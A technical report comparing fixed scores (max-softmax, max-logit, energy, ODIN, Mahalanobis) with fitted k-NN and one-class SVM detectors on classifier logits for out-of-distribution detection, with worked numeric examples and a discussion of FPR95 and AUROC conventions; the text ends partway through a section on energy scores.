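# Learned detectors on logit vectors versus fixed scores for out-of-distribution detection

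## Out-of-distribution detection and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. Researchers study it mostly for classifiers, which assign every input to one class from a fixed list, even when none fits. For example, a skin-lesion classifier will label a condition missing from its training images as one of the conditions it was trained on. A detector is a second component that flags such inputs so that a person or a safer routine can take over. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution (ID). Whether an input is OOD or ID depends on the classifier. A photograph of a house number is OOD for a classifier of animals and vehicles, but ID for a classifier of digits.

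Many detectors use a fixed formula to reduce the classifier's raw output, one number per class, to a single score. Others are fitted to the whole output. A k-nearest-neighbours (k-NN) detector measures how far a new output lies from stored outputs for training images, and a one-class support vector machine (OC-SVM) fits a boundary around those stored outputs. This report compares how well the fixed and fitted detectors catch unfamiliar inputs.

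A k-NN detector sometimes beats the usual formulas, but not by much. In *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) found that k-NN did slightly better on ten-class classifiers, with settings chosen on the test outliers themselves, and worse on classifiers with 43 and 100 classes when a single cutoff was used for all inputs. Results are also mixed when settings are fixed beforehand. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) found that k-NN beat the largest-output score on handwritten digits but lost to it on small colour photographs.

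### A house number in a ten-class classifier

In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) show with an example why a detector is needed. They took a WideResNet, a common image-recognition network, that had been trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. They then gave it a picture from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street.

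The network has no class for house numbers, but it processes the picture like any other. Its early layers turn the pixels into features, meaning the activations of the layer just before the output, of which there are usually hundreds or thousands. The last layer forms weighted sums of these features to produce ten logits, one raw number per class. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. Finally the softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into $K$ positive numbers that add up to one, and people read these as probabilities:

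$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The house number came out with a top probability of 0.99. An ordinary CIFAR-10 image got 1.0.

Part of the explanation is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. If one logit is 10 and the other nine are 2, the top probability is $e^8/(e^8+9)$, or about 0.997. Subtracting 6 from all ten logits makes the largest 4 and the rest −4, but the top probability is still 0.997. Any information about the input's familiarity in the overall level of the logits is therefore lost. The level did contain such information for the two images of Liu and colleagues. Their energy score, a single number computed from all ten logits that tends to be lower for familiar inputs, was −11.19 for the CIFAR-10 image and −7.11 for the house number.

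The rest of the explanation is that a classifier learns in training to separate its own classes from each other, but doesn't have to learn what separates them from everything else. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs. It may confidently classify an airplane as one of the two if the airplane happens to share a feature that distinguishes them. A high top probability is therefore evidence about which class fits best, but much weaker evidence that any of them fits.

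In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. Taken alone, that number is badly misleading, but a randomly chosen digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about nine times in ten. Researchers build detectors from a classifier's output because the ordering of inputs can be useful even when the absolute numbers deserve little trust.

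### Fitted scores and fixed scores

The terms "post-hoc" and "learning-based" overlap, which causes some confusion. A post-hoc detector is added to a finished classifier without retraining it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, use the term for methods that take effect only at prediction time. The term means that the classifier stays unchanged, but the detector itself may still learn from data. A k-NN detector stores outputs from training images and an OC-SVM fits a boundary, but neither changes the network's weights. Both are therefore post-hoc, although Guarrera and colleagues also call them "learning-based".

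Detection scores can be fixed or fitted to data. Max-logit, the largest logit, is a fixed score because it always assigns the same number to the same logit vector. A k-NN score is fitted because it depends on a set of stored examples, and changing that set can change a vector's nearest neighbours and therefore its score. Even a fixed score needs a cutoff, chosen from data, to separate accepted inputs from rejected ones, but the cutoff does not affect how the score ranks inputs.

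The Mahalanobis score fits awkwardly into this scheme. It measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class mean, scaled by a covariance estimate that describes how much the features normally vary and vary together. Guarrera and colleagues count it as non-learning because its formula is set in advance. But the means and covariance are estimated from training data, and Li and colleagues describe the method as fitting a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. This arguably puts it closer to k-NN than to max-logit. It also works on features, while the other detectors in the comparison work on logits. Whether Mahalanobis does better or worse than they do therefore depends both on whether fitting helps and on whether the features contain information that the logits have lost.

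### Counting the errors

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Developers usually set it so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images held out from training. This requires no outliers, which is convenient because developers seldom know what outliers the detector will encounter.

Take 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 house numbers, and suppose the detector does as well as the energy score did when Guarrera and colleagues tested it on this pairing with one threshold for all inputs:

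| | Accepted as ID | Flagged as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 CIFAR-10 images | 950 | 50 |
| 1,000 house numbers | 350 | 650 |

The 50 flagged CIFAR-10 images are false alarms. The 350 accepted house numbers are missed detections, so the missed detection rate is 350 out of 1,000, or 0.35, and a lower rate is better. On the same pairing, the top softmax probability would have accepted 480 house numbers. The threshold holds the false-alarm rate over all classes together near 5% for every detector, although the rate for a single class can be far from 5%. Detectors therefore differ in their missed detection rate.

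A system in use rarely sees equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and only 100 images of house numbers, the same detector would raise about 500 false alarms and catch 65 outliers, so most of its flags would be wrong even though its error rates hadn't changed.

The 95% figure is a convention, and researchers often also report a measure that doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises the trade-off between catches and false alarms across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input, with ties counted as half. With 1,000 images of each kind there are a million pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the detector puts 900,000 of them in the right order. Random guessing would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The nine-in-ten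 figure for digits and noise was an AUROC.

The two measures disagree on the house numbers. Liu and colleagues report a missed detection rate of 48% for the top softmax probability and 36% for energy, which is clearly better. But energy has a slightly worse AUROC, 0.910 compared with 0.919 for softmax. Energy therefore does much better at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images but must do worse at some other thresholds. Which result matters depends on how many false alarms the user can tolerate, so a claim that one detector beats another is incomplete without the measure.

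A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee a good threshold. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested ODIN on a CIFAR-10 network and the same house-number collection. ODIN rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the image before taking the top softmax probability. Its AUROC was 0.90, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 51% of the house numbers. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, both were under 19%, but finding that threshold requires the house-number images.

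### What FPR95 means depends on the paper

Most papers report missed detections under the name FPR95, short for the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. The name is ambiguous because researchers disagree on which inputs are the positives.

Papers disagree on which class is positive when they compute FPR95. If ID is positive, FPR95 is the missed detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, defines it this way, as do Liu and colleagues and Guarrera and colleagues. If OOD is positive, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. Raina and Schmah use this second convention and note the disagreement. The first version of the OpenOOD benchmark, described by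 Yang, Wang and colleagues in *OpenOOD* (2022), treated ID as positive, but version 1.5, by Zhang and colleagues, treats OOD as positive.

The choice of positive class can change FPR95 substantially. Suppose a detector's suspicion scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs and mean 3 and standard deviation 2 for OOD inputs. Accepting 95% of ID inputs puts the threshold at about 1.64, and 25% of OOD inputs fall below it. Catching 95% of OOD inputs puts the threshold at about −0.29, and 61% of ID inputs lie above it. The detector's FPR95 is therefore 25% if ID is the positive class and 61% if OOD is. Its AUROC is 0.91 either way because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, swapping the positive class and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

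Treating ID as positive is preferable in practice because the threshold depends only on ID data and stays the same for every set of outliers. Under the other convention, the threshold changes with each new set of outliers, and no deployed system could make that adjustment. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue on similar grounds that researchers should use one threshold across all the outlier sets in a test.

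### The image collections, and near and far outliers

The experiments most relevant to this question use six image datasets as ID data. The number of classes in each dataset equals the length of the logit vector, so a k-NN or OC-SVM detector on logits has to work in that many dimensions.

- MNIST: handwritten digits, 10 classes.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): photographed digits, 10 classes.
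- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 10 classes.
- GTSRB (German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark): road signs, 43 classes.
- CIFAR-100: small colour photographs like those of CIFAR-10, 100 classes.
- ImageNet: a much larger collection of photographs, 1,000 classes.

Researchers usually take outliers from other datasets and remove any classes that overlap with the training data. Guarrera and colleagues, for example, removed cats, dogs and horses from a set of animal pictures before testing CIFAR-10 classifiers on it. An input therefore counts as OOD in these tests if its class is missing from the training data. Researchers call this a semantic shift. A covariate shift, such as blurring a photograph of a dog, changes the input's appearance but not its label. Under most of these benchmarks, a classifier with a dog class should still recognise the blurred dog.

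Near OOD data resemble the training data more than far OOD data do. Yang and colleagues define near sets as those that differ from the ID data only in their classes, and far sets as those that also look obviously different. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near and MNIST and SVHN as far, so the house number is one of the easier cases by this classification. Near outliers can be almost impossible to detect. Li and colleagues trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and tested it on dogs. The Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because the training task had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats.

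The grouping of outlier sets into near and far is less principled than it sounds. Because ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied, Zhang and colleagues sorted its outlier sets by how hard they were to detect rather than by meaning. Max-logit's average AUROC is 0.76 on the near sets and 0.90 on the far ones, partly because the sets were sorted by difficulty. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted the sets by content, the top softmax probability does slightly better on the near sets (0.80) than on the far ones (0.78).

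## How each detector computes its score

Guarrera and colleagues compared seven detectors. Each reduces an input to one suspicion score $S$, and a higher score means that the input looks less like the training data. Some of the original papers use the opposite sign, which changes nothing as long as the comparison with the threshold flips too. The detectors differ in what they read, what they take from the training data and what the user has to choose:

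| Detector | Reads | Takes from training data | Settings | Extra work per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-softmax | Logits | Nothing | None | Almost none |
| Max-logit | Logits | Nothing | None | Almost none |
| Energy | Logits | Nothing | Temperature $T$ | Almost none |
| ODIN | Logits and pixel gradients | Nothing | $T$, step size $\varepsilon$ | A backward pass and a second forward pass |
| Mahalanobis | Features | Class means, covariance matrix | $\varepsilon$, if it perturbs the image | One distance per class, plus ODIN's two passes if it perturbs the image |
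| k-NN | Logits | All training vectors | $k$, metric, way of combining distances | A search through the stored vectors |
| OC-SVM | Logits | A weighted subset of training vectors | Kernel, $\gamma$, $\nu$ | One comparison per retained vector |

Five of the seven detectors need only the logits returned by querying the classifier. ODIN needs the network's gradients, and Mahalanobis needs its features.

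### Max-softmax, max-logit and energy

Take a classifier with three classes: cat, dog and truck, in that order. One of its training photographs shows a cat and has logits (9, 5, −4). The dog logit is fairly high because cats look somewhat like dogs, and the truck logit is low. This photograph will serve as the reference for two new inputs:

- Input A has logits (10, 4, −5), which is nearly the same pattern.
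- Input B has logits (10, −5, 4). Its cat logit is as high as A's, but the network finds it more like a truck than like a dog.

B's logits are unusual for a cat. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* shows the usual pattern in a real network, where a CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog has a cat logit close to its dog logit and far lower car and truck logits. A detector that used this pattern could flag B and not A.

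Max-softmax takes the largest softmax probability and reverses its sign:

$$S_{\text{max-softmax}} = -\max_k p_k$$

The largest softmax probability has no settings and uses only probabilities the classifier already computes. A and B both score 0.9975, compared with 0.982 for the reference, so both look slightly more familiar than an actual training image. They score the same because they contain the same three numbers, and the score doesn't depend on which class each number belongs to. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution, which measures how far the probabilities are from being equal for all classes. Its results were close to those of the top probability, and it also ignores the order of the logits.

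Max-logit skips the softmax:

$$S_{\text{max-logit}} = -\max_k z_k$$

The largest logit is 10 for both A and B. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) argues for using the largest logit as the score when a classifier has many similar classes. Suppose an image has logits (10, 10, −5) because it could equally well be a cat or a dog. Its top probability is only 0.5, which suggests it is out-of-distribution, although the image is familiar and merely hard to label. Its largest logit is still 10, so it gets the same score as A. Such near-ties are common with hundreds of classes.

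The results fit this explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.858 for max-logit and 0.760 for max-softmax on a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. On CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes, the two scores performed almost equally, at 0.902 and 0.901.

Energy brings in the other logits:

$$S_{\text{energy}} = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive number that controls how strongly the largest logit dominates the sum. For input A at $T = 1$, the three exponentials are about 22,026, 55 and 0.007. They add up to 22,081, whose natural logarithm is 10.0025, so the energy is −10.0025. B has the same exponentials in a different order, so its energy is the same.

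All the logits enter the formula, but very unequally. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes energy at $T = 1$ as an aggregate of all logits weighted by their exponentials. In calculus terms, raising logit $z_k$ by a small amount lowers the energy by $p_k$ times that amount. For input A this weight is 0.9975 for the cat logit and 0.0025 for the dog logit, so energy is max-logit with a tiny correction. Guarrera and colleagues give the general bound:

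$$\max_k z_k < -S_{\text{energy}} \le \max_k z_k + T \log K$$

With ten classes and $T = 1$, the two scores differ by at most 2.3, and they differ by that much only when all ten logits are equal.

At $T = 1$, the logarithm of the max-softmax score equals the energy plus the largest logit. For A, that is −10.0025 + 10 = −0.0025, the logarithm of 0.9975. Liu and colleagues use this identity to explain why max-softmax does worse: familiar images tend to have a higher largest logit and a lower energy, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

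The choice of $T$ can matter a lot. As $T$ approaches zero, energy turns into max-logit. When $T$ is very large, each $e^{z_k/T}$ is close to $1 + z_k/T$, and the formula becomes approximately

$$-S_{\text{energy}} \approx T \log K + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k .$$

The first term is the same for every input, so the detector ranks inputs by their average logit, which is 3 for A and 3.33 for the reference.

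The average logit seems to be a poor guide. Liu and colleagues raised $T$ from 1 to 1,000 and found that familiar and unfamiliar images became harder to tell apart, so they recommend $T = 1$, which leaves the user nothing to tune. Hendrycks and colleagues tested the average logit on two networks that can give a photograph several labels. Its AUROC was 0.48 and 0.56, about as good as guessing, while max-logit reached 0.91 and 0.90. Those networks don't use a softmax, so the comparison is only weak evidence about ordinary classifiers. Researchers still value energy for its simplicity. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), for example, applies it to an already trained plant-disease classifier without retraining or extra data.

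### ODIN

For an image $x$, ODIN computes its score in four steps:

1. Run the network, divide all logits by $T$ and apply the softmax. Call the largest probability $p_{\max}(x; T)$.
2. Compute the gradient of $\log p_{\max}$ with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise that probability.
3. Move every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in that direction:

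$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x; T)\big)$$

4. Run the network again on $\tilde{x}$ and use $S_{\text{ODIN}} = -p_{\max}(\tilde{x}; T)$.

The change makes every image look more familiar, but it helps detection because the gradients tend to be larger for familiar images. To a first approximation, the step raises $\log p_{\max}$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, so familiar images gain more than outliers that started from the same probability. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the approximation becomes inaccurate and detection gets worse.

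A high temperature affects the softmax score differently from the energy score. At $T = 1{,}000$ the top probability is 0.336 for A and 0.335 for the reference, both just above one third. A still scores higher, and the ordering depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. That average is 10.5 for A, from gaps of 6 and 15, and 8.5 for the reference, from gaps of 4 and 13. At high temperature, the energy score depends only on the average logit, while the softmax score depends on how far the largest logit exceeds that average. This is probably why *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* reports gains from a high $T$ and Liu and colleagues report losses.

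The gaps between logits are the same for A and B, so temperature scaling alone cannot separate them. Changing the pixels might separate them, because the effect depends on the images as well as their logits.

ODIN has no fitted weights, but its inventors tuned its temperature $T$ and step size $\varepsilon$ on outliers. For each outlier dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the combination that missed the fewest of those images. Guarrera and colleagues describe $T$ in their main text as something to be learned, but according to their appendix, they fixed $T$ at 1,000 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.0014 to avoid depending on outlier data.

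### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit the Mahalanobis detector to the features $f(x)$ in two steps. They average the features of the $N_c$ training images in each class $c$, and then they compute one covariance matrix from the deviations of all $N$ training images from their own class means:

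$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

The score of a new input is then its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$S_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \min_c \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

Suppose a network has only two features, with the cat mean at (0, 0) and the truck mean at (10, 0). Within each class, the features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Input P has features (3, 0) and input Q has (0, 3), so both are 3 units from the cat mean in ordinary distance. Both are farther from the truck mean, so their scores use the cat mean. P scores $3^2/2^2 = 2.25$ because cats vary a lot in the first feature, while Q scores $3^2/0.5^2 = 36$ because they vary little in the second. When features vary together,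 the off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ raise the score of an input that breaks the usual relation between them.

Q also shows how a detector on logits can miss an out-of-distribution input. The two class means differ only in the first feature, so a last layer that separates cats from trucks may give the second feature no weight. Q then has the same logits as a cat at the class mean, and no score computed from those logits, fixed or learned, could distinguish Q from that cat.

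*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) says that all classes share one covariance matrix because there are too few examples per class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and a typical network has 512 features. The covariance matrix of 500 feature vectors in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so the formula would fail for every class if each had its own matrix. Even the shared matrix often lacks an inverse, according to *Igeood* (2022), and the usual remedy is a pseudo-inverse. However, a pseudo-inverse gives zero weight to any direction in which the training features never vary, so the score ignores deviations in those directions, even though they would be quite good evidence that an input is out of distribution.

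The formula assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that such clouds would lead to exactly the softmax probabilities that a classifier's last layer computes. But other distributions lead to the same probabilities, so the softmax doesn't show that the features are Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested the features of each class for normality and rejected the assumption at the 5% level. With thousands of images, features that depart only slightly from a Gaussian can fail such a test, so the result doesn't show how much the departure harms detection.

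The original Mahalanobis detector fitted a good deal more than this single distance. Lee and colleagues added two things:

- They changed the image slightly, as ODIN does, but in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class mean.
- They computed a separate distance at several layers of the network and added these up with weights. A logistic regression, a simple classifier with two outcomes, learned the weights from ID images and OOD images.

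Lee and colleagues tuned the detector on a validation set of 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the outlier collection being tested. With a CIFAR-10 network and house numbers as outliers, the single distance missed 45% of the outliers, compared with 68% for max-softmax and 13% for ODIN. Changing the image reduced this to 8%, combining layers reduced it to 9%, and doing both reduced it to 4%. Most of the detector's strong performance on this pairing therefore comes from these additions. Their benefit also depends on the tuning data. When the validation outliers were replaced with ID images deliberately distorted to fool the network, the full detector missed 24%.

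Guarrera and colleagues describe a simpler version of the Mahalanobis detector. It changes the image, with $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, but they mention no weighting across layers. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well the full 2018 detector performs.

### k-nearest neighbours

Fitting a k-NN detector only involves storing the training vectors. For a new input, the detector finds the $k$ smallest distances to those vectors, either by computing every distance or by using an index to avoid most of the computation. The user chooses whether the score is the largest, mean or median of these $k$ distances. If they are 1, 2, 2 and 7, the largest is 7, the mean is 3 and the median is 2. The largest distance rises sharply when an input has only a few close neighbours, while the median changes much less.

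With the cat photograph as the only stored vector, $k$ is 1 and all three options give the same result. The Euclidean distances are

$$d(A) = \sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.73, \qquad d(B) = \sqrt{1^2 + 10^2 + 8^2} \approx 12.85 .$$

k-NN separates two inputs that max-softmax, max-logit and energy score identically, because it compares the logits class by class, dog with dog and truck with truck. This separation does not establish that B is an outlier. If the training set contained cats photographed in trucks, with logits near (10, −5, 4), B would have close neighbours and a low score.

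The metric is the least obvious setting. Besides Euclidean distance, Guarrera and colleagues tried Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences, and Chebyshev distance, which takes the largest one. The metric that their search mostly selected was Bray–Curtis, which divides the sum of the absolute differences by the sum of the absolute sums:

$$d_{\text{BC}}(u, v) = \frac{\sum_k |u_k - v_k|}{\sum_k |u_k + v_k|}$$

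For A and the reference, the differences are 1, 1 and 1 and the sums are 19, 9 and −9, so the distance is 3/37, or 0.08. For B, the differences are 1, 10 and 8 and the sums are 19, 0 and 0, because the dog and truck logits cancel, so the distance is 19/19, or 1.0.

Ecologists use Bray–Curtis to compare species counts, which are never negative, so the distance always lies between 0 and 1. Logits are often negative, which can make the distance exceed 1, or leave it undefined if the two vectors are exact opposites. A common variant avoids this by dividing by $\sum_k (|u_k| + |v_k|)$. It agrees with the first formula whenever corresponding entries have the same sign, so A's distance remains 0.08, but B's falls to 0.51. Guarrera and colleagues name the metric without giving a formula.

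Some k-NN detectors use features instead of logits. Sun and colleagues store the features of the training images and use the Euclidean distance to the $k$-th neighbour. They set $k$ to 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100, far more than the 4 to 25 neighbours that Guarrera and colleagues tried on logits. They first divide each feature vector by its length, a step they found essential. Dividing logit vectors by their length would give A a distance of 0.13 and B a distance of 1.12, but it would also erase the overall size of the logits, which max-logit and energy measure. Results for k-NN on features therefore don't carry over directly to k-NN on logits.

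According to Sun and colleagues, k-NN has an advantage over Mahalanobis because it assumes nothing about the shape of the classes and doesn't require inverting a matrix, which can be numerically unstable. The detector does have to keep the training vectors and search them for each input, but Sun and colleagues report that approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

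### One-class support vector machine

In *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*, Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) designed the OC-SVM to find a small region that contains most of a dataset, without estimating the data's density at each point.

The method first maps each vector $x$ to a point $\Phi(x)$ in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. It then looks for a flat surface in that space with most of the training points on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. With $n$ training vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the problem is

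$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\; \frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i - \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad w\cdot\Phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0 .$$

The vector $w$ gives the surface its orientation and $\rho$ its offset. Each slack variable $\xi_i$ measures how far training point $i$ falls short of the surface, and it is zero for points on the right side. The solution has the form

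$$g(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x) - \rho, \qquad S_{\text{OC-SVM}} = -g(x),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ are non-negative and add up to one. The kernel $k(x, y)$ is a formula for the dot product $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(y)$, and it spares the user from ever computing $\Phi$. Dividing $g$ by the length of $w$ gives the signed distance to the surface, and since that length is the same for every input, the ranking doesn't change. Only training vectors with $\alpha_i > 0$ matter, and these are the support vectors.

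**The kernel.** Guarrera and colleagues used the implementation in the Python library scikit-learn. Its polynomial kernel is $(\gamma\, x\cdot y + c_0)^m$, with defaults $m = 3$ and $c_0 = 0$. With these defaults and $\gamma = 1$, the kernel is the dot product cubed. The dot product of the reference with A is 90 + 20 + 20 = 130, so the kernel value is 130³, about 2.2 million. The dot product with B is 90 − 25 − 16 = 49, so the kernel value is 49³, about 118,000.

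If the reference is the only training vector and $\nu$ is below 1, its weight is one and the boundary passes through it. The reference's dot product with itself is 122, so $\rho$ is 122³, or about 1.8 million. A gets $g \approx 0.4$ million and lies inside the boundary, while B gets about −1.7 million and lies well outside. Like the k-NN score, the OC-SVM score depends on which class each logit belongs to.

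The cubic kernel helps when there are several classes. Suppose typical images of cats, dogs and trucks have logits (10, −5, −5), (−5, 10, −5) and (−5, −5, 10). These vectors add up to zero, so a weighted sum of the logits that is positive for two of them must be negative for the third. No flat surface in the original space can therefore have all three on one side and the origin on the other. But the sum of the cubed logits is 1,000 − 125 − 125 = 750 for each of the three, and the cubic kernel can represent that sum.

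The other common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|x-y\|^2}$, which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. Schölkopf and colleagues note that this kernel always makes the mapped training data separable from the origin, because all its values are positive and every mapped point has length one.

In the Gaussian kernel, $\gamma$ determines how far a training vector's influence reaches. At $\gamma = 0.01$, the kernel between the reference and A is 0.97, so A counts as very similar to the reference. At $\gamma = 1$ it is only 0.05, and the detector would need training vectors much closer to A to treat it as similar to the training data. In the cubic kernel with $c_0 = 0$, $\gamma$ multiplies every kernel value by $\gamma^3$. This leaves the weights unchanged and scales all scores equally, so $\gamma$ does not affect the ranking, apart from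 rounding in the solver.

The method provides no way to choose the kernel or $\gamma$. Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that the question of how to choose kernel parameters still had to be answered before practitioners could use the method as a black box.

**The setting ν.** The parameter $\nu$ lies between 0 and 1 and has an unusually clear meaning. As long as $\rho$ isn't zero, $\nu$ is

- an upper limit on the share of training points that the boundary leaves outside, and
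- a lower limit on the share of training points that become support vectors.

As the training set grows, the share of training points outside the boundary and the share that are support vectors both approach $\nu$, under mild conditions on the data and the kernel. In a small two-dimensional example with $\nu = 0.1$, Schölkopf and colleagues found that 3% of the points were outside and 24% were support vectors. Because the share of support vectors is at least $\nu$, a detector trained on 50,000 vectors with $\nu = 0.4$ has at least 20,000 support vectors and has to compare each new input with every one.

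### Why only the OC-SVM's ranking counts

An OC-SVM learns the boundary $g(x) = 0$. Using it directly would mean accepting every input with a positive $g$. At $\nu = 0.4$, this could reject about 40% of familiar images, which would make the detector useless in most applications. Guarrera and colleagues instead use $-g(x)$ as a score and set the usual 95% threshold on it.

In the example with one training vector, A scores about −0.4 million and B about 1.7 million. If 95% of held-out images score below 2 million, the detector accepts B, although B is outside the learned boundary. If 95% score below −0.5 million, it rejects even A, which is inside. The offset $\rho$ has no effect on which inputs are accepted, because it shifts all the scores and the new threshold by the same amount. Only the order in which the weighted kernel sum ranks the inputs matters.

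In this comparison, $\nu$ no longer controls the false-alarm rate, which is its main purpose elsewhere. It still affects the ranking, because no single weight $\alpha_i$ can exceed $1/(\nu n)$. A small $\nu$ lets a few training vectors near the edge of the data dominate the sum. At $\nu = 1$ all the weights must be equal, and the score becomes the average similarity to the whole training set. Guarrera and colleagues' search chose $\nu = 0.8$ for two classifiers. That value can work for ranking, even though the resulting boundary could exclude most of the training data, because the score is close to an average. Schölkopf and colleagues had already ranked by the raw output to list the 20 strangest images in a set of handwritten digits, many of which were atypical or mislabelled.

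### What happens when the logits grow

B tests whether a detector detects an unusual pattern among the logits. Doubling A to (20, 8, −10) and halving it to (5, 2, −2.5) tests how the detector responds to the logits' overall size. The arrows in the table show whether higher or lower scores mean more normal. Distances and kernel values are computed relative to the single reference (9, 5, −4).

| | A | B | Doubled A | Halved A |
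|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability ↑ | 0.9975 | 0.9975 | 0.99999 | 0.952 |
| Largest logit ↑ | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |
| Energy, $T = 1$ ↓ | −10.0025 | −10.0025 | −20.00001 | −5.05 |
| Euclidean distance ↓ | 1.73 | 12.85 | 12.88 | 5.22 |
| Bray–Curtis distance ↓ | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Cubic kernel ↑ | 2,197,000 | 117,649 | 17,576,000 | 274,625 |
| Gaussian kernel, $\gamma = 0.01$ ↑ | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

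Halving the logits of A makes it look less normal under every score. Doubling them makes it look more normal under max-softmax, max-logit, energy and the cubic kernel, because these scores never rate an input as less normal when its logits grow in the same proportions. Doubling makes A look less normal under both distances and the Gaussian kernel, because it moves A further from anything in the training set.

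Being fitted to data therefore doesn't determine how a detector's score responds to the size of a logit vector. An OC-SVM scores doubled A as max-logit does when its kernel is cubic, and as k-NN does when its kernel is Gaussian. The response also depends on the distance metric. Doubled A is as far from the reference as the strange cat B in Euclidean distance, but only about a third as far in Bray–Curtis distance, because Bray–Curtis divides by the overall size of the vectors.

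Which reaction is better depends on the outliers. If unfamiliar images mostly produce small logits, as in Liu and colleagues' house-number example, rewarding large logits is sensible and a distance gains nothing by penalising them. If some unfamiliar images produce unusually large logits, max-logit and energy will accept them with more confidence than they accept real cats, and only a detector that can treat a logit as too large will catch them. A full training set reduces the difference between the two reactions, because some ordinary cat photographs may well have logits near (20, 8, −10), in which case doubled A has close neighbours and even Euclidean k-NN scores it as normal.

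## What theory says the full logit vector can add

Guarrera and colleagues motivate learned detectors by arguing that energy, which uses every logit, catches more outliers than max-logit, which uses only the largest, so a function fitted to all the logits might catch more still. This may well be true, but energy is poor evidence for it, because energy is nearly the same score as max-logit on most inputs, and the small difference doesn't depend on which classes the other logits belong to.

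### How much energy depends on the other logits

Let $m$ be the largest logit and let $d_k = m - z_k$ be the gap between it and logit $k$. At $T = 1$, taking $e^m$ out of the sum gives

$$-S_{\text{energy}} = \log \sum_{k} e^{z_k} = m + \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne \text{top}} e^{-d_k}\Big).$$

The first term is max-logit with its sign reversed. No gap is negative, so each exponential in the second term is at most 1, which gives the upper limit of $\log K$.

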